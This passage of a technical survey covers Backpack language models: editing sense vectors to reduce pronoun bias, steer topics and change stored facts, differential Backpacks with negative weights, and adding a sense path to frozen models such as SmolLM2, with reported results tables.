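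Hewitt and colleagues put 40 profession words into 13 templates to make prefixes such as "My CEO said that", which don't reveal the person's gender. For each prefix, they divided the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other. The bias ratio is the average of these values over all the prefixes, and an unbiased model would score 1. A few extreme prefixes can dominate the average. For example, if nine prefixes have a value of 2 and one has a value of 52, the bias ratio is 7.

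For comparison, the researchers projected the direction from "she" to "he" out of each profession word's embedding in an ordinary Transformer. In both models, they also tried removing only a fraction, which they fitted for each word using five other sentence openings.

| Model and edit | Bias ratio | Fall in the ratio | Fall in the excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 | – | – |
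| Transformer, direction removed | 6.72 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer, fitted fraction removed | 7.02 | 0% | 0% |
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 | – | – |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 34% | 44% |
| Backpack, fitted fraction removed | 2.16 | 50% | 65% |

The paper reports the percentages in the last column. For example, removing sense 10 lowers the excess by 44%, from 3.34 to 1.88, but lowers the ratio itself by only a third.

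The fitted fractions did better than complete removal, so complete removal must have been the wrong amount for at least some professions. Even a fitted fraction can't suit every prefix, and some of the remaining bias probably comes from other senses or from the weights on other words.

The experiment shows that sense 10 is a good place to edit a Backpack, but its comparison with the Transformer doesn't establish that Transformers are hard to debias. The Backpack was much less biased before any editing, and Hewitt and colleagues say they have no strong hypothesis as to why. The Transformer edit is also a weak baseline because it changes the embedding before the first layer, and the 12 layers that follow can still recover the stereotype from whatever else the embedding contains.

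Sun and Hewitt repeated the test on their Chinese Backpack by removing sense 15 from one character of a profession word. The ratio for "soldier" fell from 58.1 to 21.3 and that for "police" from 23.6 to 9.5, but the ratio for "teacher" fell only from 4.7 to 3.7. Removing the sense from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one. Reducing sense 3 helped with "police" but not with other words, and they found no single sense that worked for every word.

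The sense's number is arbitrary. In *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, Chen and Kim found that sense 44 of an English Backpack with 64 senses plays the role of sense 10. They located it by calculating how much each sense in the prefix adds to the difference between two words' logits, such as "she" minus "he".

The same calculation shows that the obvious word isn't always the right one to edit. After "the author laughs and", the next verb should be singular, and sense 5 of "the" has more influence on this than the senses of "author" because it strongly lowers the logits of plural verbs. To test the role of the weights, Chen and Kim kept the sense vectors of the singular sentence but used the weights from its plural version. In all 20 sentences of this type, the model then gave the plural verb a higher probability than the singular one, despite the singular subject. Rescaling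 sense 5 of "the" controls the verb, but "the" is so common that the edit would have effects almost everywhere.

### Steering towards a topic

To steer generated text towards a topic, Hewitt and colleagues scored all of the roughly 800,000 sense vectors by how much they promote a few topic words, such as "arts" and "culture". They then increased the contributions of the highest-scoring senses. The strongest setting multiplies the contributions of the top 20% of senses by 3.3 and those of the next 20% by 3. These factors shrink back towards 1 as the text becomes more related to the topic.

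The comparison method was PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models, 2019), which uses gradients to adjust a Transformer's activations during generation and is considerably slower than editing a Backpack's word vectors. Each method generated 500 texts for each of 17 topics, and a classifier labeled each text as on or off topic. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score.

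| Method | On topic | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no steering | 6.8% | 0.95 |
| PPLM, moderate | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| PPLM, strong | 37.7% | 0.41 |
| PPLM, strongest | 40.8% | 0.25 |
| Backpack, no steering | 7.4% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, moderate | 24.3% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strongest | 35.3% | 0.83 |

The Transformer wrote slightly better text than the Backpack without steering, but steering reduced the Backpack's text quality much less for a similar gain in topic accuracy. Nearly two thirds of the Backpack's texts were still off topic at the strongest setting.

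The effect on the logits is still computable, but its sign can vary between prefixes because the method boosts many senses at once.

Multiplying contributions also tends to make the logits more extreme, which concentrates the probability on fewer words. Chen and Kim corrected for this by dividing the sum by the root mean square of the multipliers. Topic accuracy at the strongest setting rose to 42.8%, but they couldn't measure MAUVE, so the effect on quality is unknown.

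### Replacing Apple with HP

The third edit makes the model associate the MacBook with HP instead of Apple. Write $r$ for the embedding of "Apple", $s$ for that of "HP", and $C_\ell$ for sense $\ell$ of "MacBook". Each of the 16 senses becomes

$$C'_\ell = C_\ell - \frac{C_\ell\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r + \frac{C_\ell\cdot r}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s .$$

The first change removes the sense's component along "Apple", and the second adds a matching amount of "HP". A sense that had nothing to do with Apple stays the same. (The published formula divides by the squared length of one of Apple's sense vectors where a projection needs $\lVert r\rVert^2$, presumably by mistake.)

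Suppose a sense gives "Apple" a score of 10. If $r$ and $s$ are perpendicular, the edit lowers that score to 0 and raises the score of "HP" by 10. But the names of two computer companies are likely to have similar embeddings. If $r$ and $s$ have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.3, the edit lowers the score of "Apple" only to 3 and raises the score of "HP" by only 7.

The edit changes all 16 senses, but always along the same combination of $r$ and $s$. The logit of any word $w$ therefore changes by

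$$\left(\sum_\ell a_\ell(x)\,C_\ell\cdot r\right)\left(\frac{e_w\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}-\frac{e_w\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\right),$$

where $a_\ell(x)$ is the total weight on sense $\ell$ of "MacBook". Only the first bracket depends on the prefix. If every sense of "MacBook" favours "Apple" or is neutral, this bracket is never negative and the effect has a constant sign. If some senses lower the logit of "Apple", the edit could work backwards after prefixes that give those senses most of the weight.

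Hewitt and colleagues show only a few samples of text from edited models. In one, the model continues a sentence about the MacBook's form factor with "but HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". In another, the edit changes the American football player Tom Brady's team from the Patriots to the Colts. They report no success rate, no test of whether the edits changed other facts, and no comparison with ROME, so the method's reliability is unclear.

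### Learning from one simple example

In all these edits, people decided what kind of change to make to the vectors, and for gender they also picked the sense by inspection. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) automated both steps in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* and set stricter rules for judging an edit. The editor gets one simple example of each desired behaviour, the tests use different and usually more complex text, and the model's general ability to predict text must hardly change.

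| Task | Simple example | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "The capital of Romania is", with the answer | A paragraph that leads up to the capital | Probability of at least 20% |
| Company heads | "The CEO of Renault is", with the answer | A paragraph that leads up to the name | At least 5% |
| New entities | A paragraph about a singer or product | The start of its Wikipedia article | At least 5% on a related name |
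| Stereotypes | A group and a stereotyped trait | A natural sentence with the same trait | Below 0.1% |
| Pronouns | "The nurse said", with "he" and "she" | Longer openings with the same job | Within a factor of 1.5 of each other |
| Rare verbs | A short sentence with the right and wrong verb form | More complex sentences | Right form 16 times as likely |

The cap on damage limits how much the average loss on general web text can rise, where loss is the negative log-probability of the next token. The researchers used caps of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. For a model with a perplexity of 20.1, the loosest cap allows perplexity to rise to about 20.16 and the strictest to about 20.1006.

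They first tried three methods on seven Pythia models, which are ordinary Transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Full finetuning trains every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains only a low-rank change to certain matrices, here those of the feed-forward blocks. MEMIT writes new values into feed-forward blocks directly. Under the middle cap, LoRA did best on average and full finetuning worst. None of the three made a meaningful difference to stereotypes or new entities.

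MEMIT was at a disadvantage because it normally needs to know which words name the subject. Without that information, the researchers had to treat the whole prompt as the subject, so MEMIT stored its edit at the last word of "The nurse said" instead of at "nurse". Telling it the right words made a huge difference to three tasks. The table shows gains in success rate for the largest Pythia model, in percentage points:

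| Task | Whole prompt as subject | Subject marked |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2.7 | 21.0 |
| Company heads | 1.7 | 21.8 |
| Pronouns | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Stereotypes | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Rare verbs | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The gain on pronouns surprised the researchers. It also confirms that the 2023 baseline was weak, because a better-placed edit can considerably reduce pronoun bias in a Transformer.

Later work suggests that ordinary training compares better with specialised editing methods than people had assumed. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that editing studies had typically trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Making repeated passes over all 1,000 facts instead raised the success of one finetuning method on Llama 3 8B from 75.3% to 99.7%. With larger batches and a better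 choice of which matrix to train, finetuning beat the best specialised methods by an average of 34% in success rate. These tests don't impose the tight cap on general loss that was the main obstacle for full finetuning in the 2024 study.

### Training only a few senses

Sense finetuning, the method that Hewitt, Chen and colleagues designed for the Backpack, begins by choosing which sense vectors to train. Each sense $c$ gets a score,

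$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_t \alpha_{tc} - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \alpha_{tc}\right],$$

where the first sum is the total weight on the sense while the model predicts the target words of the example, and the second term is its average total weight in general text. The researchers usually set $\kappa$ to 1,000, which rules out senses of common words. A sense of "is" might have a weight of 0.5 in the example and an average of 0.001 elsewhere, giving a score of −0.5. A sense of a country's name with a weight of 0.2 and an average of 0.00001 would score 0.19.

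For each example, the method trains the 5 to 12 highest-scoring senses by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing predictions on general text. Everything else stays fixed, including the Transformer that computes the weights. The method updates each trained sense independently, so the senses of other words don't change.

Ignoring the penalty, the gradient has a simple form. If the model should predict the word $y$ and currently gives each word $w$ a probability $p_w$, a training step moves a sense $c$ in the direction

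$$\alpha_c\left(e_y - \sum_w p_w\,e_w\right).$$

The sense moves towards the embedding of the target word and away from the average embedding of the words the model currently predicts. Senses with more weight in the example move further, and the steps shrink as the target becomes more likely. For the pronoun task, the average embedding cancels out, and each step moves the sense along $e_{\text{he}}-e_{\text{she}}$ in whichever direction narrows the gap.

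One training example was "The capital of Nauru is Yaren". The method chose senses of "aur", one of the tokens in "Nauru", and training raised their scores for the two tokens of "Yaren". Those senses now make "Yaren" more likely in any text where they receive weight.

The table shows gains in percentage points for the 170M Backpack under the strictest cap:

| Task | Success before | Full finetuning | LoRA | Sense finetuning |
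|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 76.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Capitals | 9.9% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Company heads | 3.1% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Pronouns | 9.2% | −0.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| Rare verbs | 56.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| New entities | 23.0% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 29.6% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Pronouns and rare verbs account for nearly four fifths of the average gain. Even after sense finetuning, only about 21% of the pronoun tests succeed. The edits should usually move the log-odds gap in the intended direction, but how far they move it varies with the weight on the edited senses. A test succeeds only if the gap ends up between −0.41 and 0.41.

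Sense finetuning's advantage over full finetuning is smaller when the cap is looser. Under the middle cap, the average gains were 6.0 points for sense finetuning and 0.8 for full finetuning. Under the loosest, they were 8.6 and 5.7, and full finetuning did slightly better on company heads, rare verbs and new entities. The results table has no row for MEMIT on the Backpack. MEMIT's 32-point gain on pronouns with Pythia is larger than any gain in this experiment, but Pythia is about 40 times as big as the Backpack and MEMIT had extra information.

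Looser caps also let the edits affect predictions that should stay the same. To measure this, the researchers wrote texts about the same or similar subjects whose answers the edit should not change. For instance, a model edited to reduce a stereotype about a group should still be able to define the group. Under the loosest cap, sense finetuning raised the loss from 51.9 to 59.1 on these definitions and from 58.1 to 63.5 on the texts for rare verbs. Under the strictest cap, the increases were 0.1 or less.

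This is the downside of an edit whose effect varies only in strength. If the edit makes a sense of "researchers" contribute less to predicting "coldhearted" and similar words, it does so in definitions as well as stereotypes, unless the weights differ. The cap on general loss does little to limit this damage because any one edited word is rare in general text. Pronouns were an exception. When a text had already used "her" for a nurse, the edited model chose the matching pronoun as well as before, probably because it can copy from the earlier one.

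### Passing the edits to a larger model

Few people would choose a 170M model for real work, so Hewitt, Chen and colleagues transferred the edits to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which uses the same tokens. They ran the Backpack with and without its edits and added the difference to GPT-J's output:

$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p_{\text{GPT-J}} + \beta\left(\log p_{\text{edited}} - \log p_{\text{original}}\right) + \text{constant}.$$

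The constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The researchers chose $\beta$ as close to 1 as the cap allowed. Running the Backpack twice takes little more computation than running it once, because the edits don't change the weights and only the final sum needs recomputing.

GPT-J has no sense vectors, but this gives it some of the Backpack's predictability. Up to a constant shared by all tokens, its logits change by $\beta$ times the change in the Backpack's logits, which one can compute from the sense vectors and the weights. The table compares the average gains, in percentage points, with those from training GPT-J itself:

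| Allowed rise in general loss | Full finetuning of GPT-J | LoRA on GPT-J | Backpack's change added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.01% | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Under the strictest cap, training improves GPT-J very little before it exceeds the limit, so the Backpack's small, well-targeted change works better. Under a looser cap, training can improve GPT-J more than the Backpack's change can. Under the middle cap, LoRA raised GPT-J's success on company heads by 16.6 points, while the Backpack's change raised it by 1.0. That change had improved the Backpack itself by only 0.6 points on the same task.

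The size of the correction also matches the Backpack's errors rather than GPT-J's. If an edit shifts the pronoun gap by −1.5 because the Backpack's gap was 1.5, it will overshoot after a prefix where GPT-J's gap was 0.5. This may be why the gain on pronouns under the strictest cap was 12.0 points in the Backpack but 4.7 in GPT-J.

### Gender bias in search results

Later researchers also used the Backpack to reduce gender bias. Skianis and colleagues cut it by up to 39.7% by suppressing a sense in a Backpack that allows negative weights. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) applied a similar edit to a search engine in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*. They replaced the output layer of the 170M Backpack with one that scores a passage's relevance to a query, and trained the model on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages.

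To find the gendered senses, the researchers took pairs such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman" and compared the two words' vectors for each sense. A sense separates the genders most clearly when these vectors point in opposite directions. The researchers picked the two most gendered senses by this measure and multiplied the vectors for those senses by $\lambda$ for every word in the text, not only professions.

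The bias measure compares how strongly female words ("she", "woman", "her") and male words feature in the top results for 1,765 queries that don't mention gender. Ranking quality is measured by MRR@10, which is higher when a relevant passage appears nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Ranker | Bias in the top 10 | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 0.062 | 0.194 |
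| GPT-2 | – | 0.316 |
| Backpack, unedited | 0.064 | 0.334 |
| Backpack, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.053 | 0.325 |

Halving the two senses reduced bias by 10% to 17%, depending on the measure and the number of results, and lowered ranking quality by about 3%. The bias results don't include the GPT-2 ranker, so it is unclear whether the Backpack is less biased than an ordinary Transformer trained for the same job.

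Afzali and colleagues pass the weighted sum through a two-layer network to get the relevance score, so the Backpack's guarantee doesn't apply, and the same change to a sense can raise one passage's score and lower another's. The bias measure averages signed differences, so a query whose results lean towards men can cancel one whose results lean towards women. The average could therefore fall even if the biases on individual queries grew.

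## What the linear output costs, and how it can be relaxed or added later

Afzali and colleagues put a small network after the weighted sum, which removed the Backpack's guarantee. Skianis and colleagues measured how much such a network helps a language model and how much it reduces predictability. They also tried a differential Backpack, which keeps the output linear but can give a sense a negative weight, so context can make a sense lower the scores of words it normally raises.

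### Weights that can subtract

In the original Backpack, the most that context can do about an unwanted sense is to push its weight towards zero. The differential Backpack computes the weights for sense $\ell$ from two attention maps and subtracts one from the other:

$$\alpha_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right) - \lambda_\ell\,\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right).$$

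Each map has its own queries and keys, and $\lambda_\ell$ is a learned number. The formula comes from *Differential Transformer* (2024), which uses it in ordinary attention heads to cancel noise that both maps share. With $\lambda_\ell = 0.85$, a word that gets 0.1 from the first map and 0.6 from the second has a weight of 0.1 − 0.85 × 0.6 = −0.41. The weights for one sense now sum to $1-\lambda_\ell$ instead of 1.

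Skianis and colleagues illustrate this with the word "bank". They looked at the weights that two of its senses receive at the word itself, in a sentence about a river and in one about money:

| Model and sense of "bank" | River context | Financial context |
|---|---|---|
| Differential Backpack, finance sense | +0.33 | +0.46 |
| Differential Backpack, river sense | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Original Backpack, finance sense | +0.09 | +0.36 |
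| Original Backpack, river sense | +0.07 | +0.06 |

With a weight of −0.50, the river sense lowers the logits of "River" and "rivers" by half of what it would add at full weight. The original Backpack can only reduce the sense's weight to near zero. However, even in the river sentence, the differential Backpack gives the river sense a negative weight and the finance sense a positive one, the reverse of what one would expect. Context still moves both weights in the right direction.

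It isn't a typical case either. Skianis and colleagues took trained models, set all the negative weights to zero and rescaled the rest. The loss rose by 2.45 after words with a single dictionary meaning and by 2.24 after words with eight or more, whereas ambiguous words should have been affected most if subtraction mainly cancelled wrong meanings. Perplexity in the smallest model rose from 23.5 to 350, but that is a poor measure of how much subtraction helps, because the rest of the model had learned to rely on it. A Backpack trained without subtraction from the start is only about one point worse.

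Subtraction also lets a sense's contribution from two tokens lie outside the line segment between their vectors $u$ and $v$, where the original Backpack confines it. A differential Backpack can reach $1.5u-0.5v$, for example. Skianis and colleagues trained small models to produce such points. With one sense per token, the original design's squared error stayed at 0.275, while the differential design's reached zero. With 16 senses, both solved the task, because one sense can store $1.5u$ and another $-0.5u$, which has the effect of subtraction without negative weights.

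This theory therefore predicts that the advantage will fade as the number of senses grows, but in real language models it doesn't fade steadily. Subtraction lowered perplexity by 3.8% with 4 senses per token, 5.0% with 16 and 3.4% with 64. Skianis and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain this pattern.

### The effect can now change sign

Adding a vector $d$ to one sense of "CEO" still changes the logit of any token $w$ by $a(x)\,(e_w\cdot d)$, which the editor can compute from the unedited run. But $a(x)$, the total weight on the edited sense, now lies between $-\lambda$ and 1, so it can be negative.

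The invented edit from earlier shifts the gap between "he" and "she" by −4 at full weight. After a prefix where the sense has a weight of 0.5, the gap falls from 4.0 to 2.0. After a prefix where the weight is −0.2, the gap rises from 1.0 to 1.8, and the odds for "he" go from 2.7:1 to 6:1. The same edit reduces the bias after one text and worsens it after another, which could not happen in the original Backpack.

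Such reversals may be common. In the 70M model, negative weights make up 45% of the total absolute weight, and the share for individual senses ranges from 26% to 61%. Every sense has both positive and negative weights, so an editor can't avoid the problem by picking a sense that is always added. They can check the sign for a given prefix before making the edit, but the sign may differ for the next prefix.

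The differential Backpack still has more structure than a Transformer. One number, $a(x)$, scales the change in every logit, so if a prefix reverses an edit's effect on the logit of "he", it reverses the effect on every other token's logit too.

### Perplexity at equal size

In 2023, Hewitt and colleagues' Backpack with 170 million parameters matched a Transformer with 124 million. Skianis and colleagues ran a harder test, giving both designs the same number of parameters and the same training. The table shows perplexity on held-out text. WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles.

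| Size and training text | Transformer | Original Backpack | Differential Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, WikiText-103 | 21.09 | 24.60 | 23.52 |
| 170M, OpenWebText | – | 23.84 | 23.15 |
| 350M, OpenWebText | 18.02 | 20.48 | 19.96 |

At 70M parameters, the original Backpack's perplexity is 17% higher than the Transformer's, and subtraction removes 31% of that gap. At 350M, it removes 21%. Subtraction lowers the original Backpack's perplexity by 4.4% at 70M, 2.9% at 170M and 2.5% at 350M. The 70M and 170M Backpacks were each trained three times, and the differences are many times larger than the variation between runs, but the 350M models and the Transformers were each trained only once. Nobody has tested whether subtraction still helps at billions of parameters. The extra attention map adds less than 1% more parameters but slows training by 12% to 16%.

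Several control experiments support the claim that subtraction is responsible. Adding the two maps instead of subtracting one gave a perplexity of 24.30, achieving 28% of the improvement. Scaling a single map by a learned number gave 24.51. Removing the softmax, so that weights could take any positive or negative value, gave 26.67, which is worse than the original, so the model seems to need some constraint to train well. Differential attention did little for an ordinary Transformer (21.00). Using it in the Transformer inside the differential Backpack eliminated the gain, with a perplexity of 24.78.

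### Fewer layers, not linearity

Skianis and colleagues argue that most of the remaining gap comes from the Backpack having fewer layers, rather than from its linear output. At 70 million parameters, the ordinary Transformer has 14 layers and the Backpack has only 8, because the part that produces its sense vectors uses many of the parameters.

They therefore trained an 8-layer Transformer with 51 million parameters. Its perplexity was 23.38, so having six fewer layers raised the Transformer's perplexity by 2.29 points. The differential Backpack's perplexity was 23.52, only 0.14 higher than the shallower Transformer's.

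They also made the output nonlinear by adding a small feed-forward network after the weighted sum. Perplexity fell from 23.52 to 23.09, closing 18% of the 2.43-point gap to the 14-layer Transformer.

This is good evidence that a linear output step does little harm to prediction. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of the Backpack's whole design, because the added network still receives only a weighted sum of fixed word vectors. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much a model loses by compressing everything it knows about the prefix into that sum. The 8-layer comparison includes this loss, but there the Backpack predicts slightly worse despite having 19 million more parameters, which make it easier to edit but don't improve its predictions. With the number of parameters fixed, the Backpack predicts the full 2.43 points worse, whatever the cause.

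### Predictability with and without the extra network

The feed-forward network's small gain in perplexity comes at a high price in predictability. Skianis and colleagues ran the removal test described earlier on models with each kind of output:

| Output | Rank correlation of predicted and actual effects | Typical error in size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (all types of weights) | 1.00 | 0.0001% |
| Original Backpack plus network | 0.77 | 48% |
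| Differential Backpack plus network | 0.82 | 44% |

If the calculation predicts that removing a sense will lower a logit by 1.0, the actual change in these last two models would typically differ from the prediction by nearly 0.5. The predictions still rank the senses fairly well, so they could help someone find a sense worth editing, but they are no longer accurate enough for choosing the strength of the edit.

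The exact contributions also affect the prediction. In the differential Backpack, removing the ten largest contributions to the correct token's logit made the token about 40 times less likely on average, while removing ten random ones made almost no difference.

### Debiasing with negative weights

A differential Backpack also allows a new kind of edit, which Skianis and colleagues tested on pronoun bias. For each of 20 profession nouns, they found the sense that most favours one of "he" and "she" over the other. They tried halving the weight on that sense, removing the weight, and suppressing the sense by replacing its weight $\alpha$ with $-|\alpha|$.

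In this model, suppression changes a positive weight $\alpha$ by $-2\alpha$ and leaves a negative weight unchanged. The change is never positive, so the effect on each logit has a constant sign. Removal lacks this useful property because it changes the weight by $-\alpha$, which can be positive or negative. An editor can therefore restore the constant sign, but only with an edit that checks the sign of each weight as the model runs.

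The table shows the average absolute difference between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she" over six sentence templates. The brackets show the collateral damage, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the edit, counting only words unrelated to gender. It is zero if those predictions don't change.

| Model | Bias before | Sense removed | Sense suppressed |
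|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 70M | 1.14 | 0.98 (0.007) | 0.86 (0.030) |
| Differential, 70M | 1.77 | 1.58 (0.024) | 1.47 (0.095) |
| Original, 170M | 1.74 | 1.20 (0.052) | 1.19 (0.173) |
| Differential, 170M | 1.92 | 1.38 (0.015) | 1.16 (0.056) |
| Original, 350M | 1.29 | 0.96 (0.037) | 0.93 (0.233) |
| Differential, 350M | 1.49 | 1.16 (0.011) | 1.01 (0.042) |

At 170M, suppression cuts the differential Backpack's bias by 39.7%, compared with 31.4% for the original, and does less than a third of the damage. The 350M models show the same pattern. The result reverses at 70M, where suppression cuts the differential Backpack's bias by only 17%, compared with 25% for the original, and does three times the damage. Skianis and colleagues can't explain the reversal, and since they trained one model of each kind for this test, chance could have affected the results at any size.

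The percentages also overstate the differential Backpack's advantage, because it starts with more bias. After editing, the two designs have about the same bias. At 350M, removing the sense from the original Backpack leaves a bias of 0.96 with damage of 0.037, both slightly better than with suppression in the differential one (1.01 and 0.042). Skianis and colleagues describe the differential design's advantage as better control rather than lower bias.

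None of these edits noticeably affects general text prediction. Perplexity changes by less than 0.004, as expected, since each edit changes a single sense of a few nouns.

### Converting a model that already exists

All these models were trained as Backpacks from the start, but most people who want to edit a model already have an ordinary Transformer. Skianis and colleagues read fixed word vectors from a Transformer's attention heads without any further training, but these vectors correlated much less with human ratings of word relatedness than learned senses did (at most 0.55, against 0.73).

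In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji tried a full conversion of SmolLM2-360M, a small English model. They replaced its output with a Backpack's weighted sum, using 32 senses per token, and trained the converted model in several ways. Factual recall is the share of fill-in-the-blank facts for which the model's top answer is right.

| Version | Perplexity | Factual recall |
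|---|---|---|
| Original SmolLM2-360M | 25.1 | 31.6% |
| Converted, ordinary further training | 356.9 | 7.0% |
| Converted, trained to imitate the original | 196.3 | 4.2% |
| The same, with the original layers frozen | 236.9 | 12.5% |

Every conversion ruined the model. The frozen version is the most informative because it kept the original inner Transformer and output matrix unchanged. Training had not damaged the original layers, so the problem had to come from forcing their results through a weighted sum.

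Cruz and Aji blame the narrowness of the sum, since the best 32 directions capture only 84.9% of the variance in SmolLM2's final activations. They point out that this isn't a proof. One gap in the argument is that the measurement uses the same 32 directions for every text, while each token in a Backpack has its own 32 vectors. Thirty tokens therefore supply 960 vectors, as many as the activation has entries.

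The results of Skianis and colleagues also suggest that the Backpack's form alone doesn't explain the rise in perplexity after conversion. Their Backpacks trained from scratch had a perplexity 11% to 14% higher than that of a Transformer of similar size, whereas conversion multiplied perplexity by 8 to 14. The main difficulty seems to be reproducing another model's activations.

### A sense path beside a frozen model

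Cruz and Aji's remedy, called ACROS, keeps the original activation and adds the weighted sum to it. If $h_i$ is the activation that SmolLM2 would normally pass to its output matrix, ACROS replaces it with

$$h_i' = h_i + g\sum_{j\le i}\sum_{\ell}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell .$$

The gate $g$ is a single learned number, the same for every text. It starts at zero, so the combined model is initially identical to SmolLM2. Training adjusts only the gate, the network that produces the sense vectors, and the attention step that produces the weights. These add 131 million parameters to the original 362 million. Half of the training objective is next-token prediction and half is matching the original model's output. A small added penalty keeps a token's sense vectors from all pointing in the same direction.

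After about 10.5 billion tokens of training, perplexity was 25.09 and factual recall was 31.8%, both practically the same as before. The method also worked on two other model families, Pythia and OPT.

ACROS brings back the original Backpack's guarantee for edits to its sense vectors. Adding $d$ to one sense of "CEO" changes the logit of $w$ by $g\,a(x)\,(e_w\cdot d)$. The weights are softmax outputs and $g$ never changes, so the effect is computable and has a constant sign. (The trained gate happens to be negative, at −0.051, which flips the direction of every sense but does so consistently.)

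Cruz and Aji tested the senses as controls on 5,161 cases in which people had suggested substitutes for a word in a sentence, such as "story" or "piece" for "article". They prompted the model for a substitute and multiplied one sense of the target word by 1.2. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the human suggestions taken together.

| How the sense is chosen | Change in log-probability | Cases that improve |
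|---|---|---|
| Best sense, chosen with the human answers | +0.00164 | 100% |
| Sense that fits the model's own top predictions | +0.00111 | 89.8% |
| Sense with the largest contribution | +0.00001 | 49.6% |
| Random sense | −0.00001 | 50.6% |

The 100% is weak evidence because a random sense helps about half the time, so the best of 32 should almost always help a little. The 89.8% is better evidence, since choosing that sense doesn't require the answers. But the effects are tiny. A change of +0.00164 would raise a probability from 10% to 10.016%.

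An editor could strengthen the effect by multiplying the sense by a larger number. Using 21 instead of 1.2 would make every change in the logits exactly 100 times as large. Side effects grow faster than the logit changes, because for small edits the Kullback–Leibler divergence rises with the square of the strength.

This also matters for Cruz and Aji's comparison of the senses with an ordinary intervention, which changes one entry of SmolLM2's final activation. The ordinary edit, also chosen with the human answers, had 6.2 times the effect of the best sense and 31 times the divergence. Strengthening the sense edit to match that effect would multiply its divergence by about 39. At equal effect, the ordinary edit therefore appears to cause slightly less divergence, although Cruz and Aji conclude that the senses steer more precisely. The senses offer a control tied to a particular word, with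 a guaranteed direction.

The side path was weaker in a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, where the gate shrank to −0.018 and the best sense's effect fell to +0.00089. The senses also matched human ratings of word relatedness less well. Cruz and Aji think that a more capable model leaves the side path less to improve, so opening the gate does little to lower the training loss. The objective makes this likely, since half of it trains the model to match the original model's output, and a closed gate already does that.

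### Moving senses to another language

Sense vectors might also help a model learn a new language. In *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) adapted English Backpacks to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish with a method called SENSIA, which trains on sentences paired with their translations. The training objective has three parts. The first makes the average weighted sum for a sentence more similar to its translation's than to those of other sentences. The second does the same for the Transformer's activations, and the third is next-token prediction in the new language.

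The adapted models scored 3.6 percentage points higher on average than GPT-2 finetuned on the same text, and about the same as models trained from scratch on two to four times as much text in the new language. The tests were hard for models this small. On a reading test with four options, the adapted models scored 28% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Adaptation to Chinese worked less well, because the English tokenizer breaks Chinese text into long strings of fragments.

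The study also includes some of the largest Backpacks so far, with an inner Transformer of 762 million parameters. Larger models did better on every test, but Cruz and colleagues didn't compare them with Transformers of the same size.

An adapted Backpack is still a Backpack, so its edits stay predictable. Whether an edit found in English carries over is another matter. Cruz and colleagues compared how the senses of a word relate to one another with the same pattern for its translation, and found correlations of 0.25 to 0.30. Without the alignment training they were 0.16 to 0.21. Some structure survives, but an editor couldn't assume that sense 10 does the same job in both languages. (The "he" and "she" test wouldn't transfer in any case, since none of the four languages makes that distinction.)

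Cruz and Aji also applied SENSIA to ACROS. Averaged over the same four languages, perplexity fell to 7.9, compared with 79.3 for the converted Backpack with frozen layers. ACROS is therefore a much better starting point than a failed conversion, but we can't tell whether the sense path is the reason, because their comparisons don't include a plain SmolLM2 finetuned on the same translations.

### What a side path leaves out of reach

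Every contribution to a Backpack's logits comes from a sense vector, whereas ACROS uses sense vectors only in a side path that adds a small correction to a frozen model, SmolLM2. By Cruz and Aji's measure, the side path contributes about 1.7% of the prediction. The exact breakdown into senses covers only this correction. Setting every sense vector to zero would restore the original SmolLM2, including whatever it has learned about CEOs and pronouns.

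The side path can still counteract a bias in the frozen model. If a sense of "CEO" has a weight of 0.5, an added vector with a score of 78 for "he" minus "she" would shift the gap by 78 × 0.5 × (−0.051), or about −2. The direction of this shift is guaranteed after every prefix. But its size depends on the side path's weights, while the size of the bias depends on the frozen model, and nothing in the training makes the two vary together.

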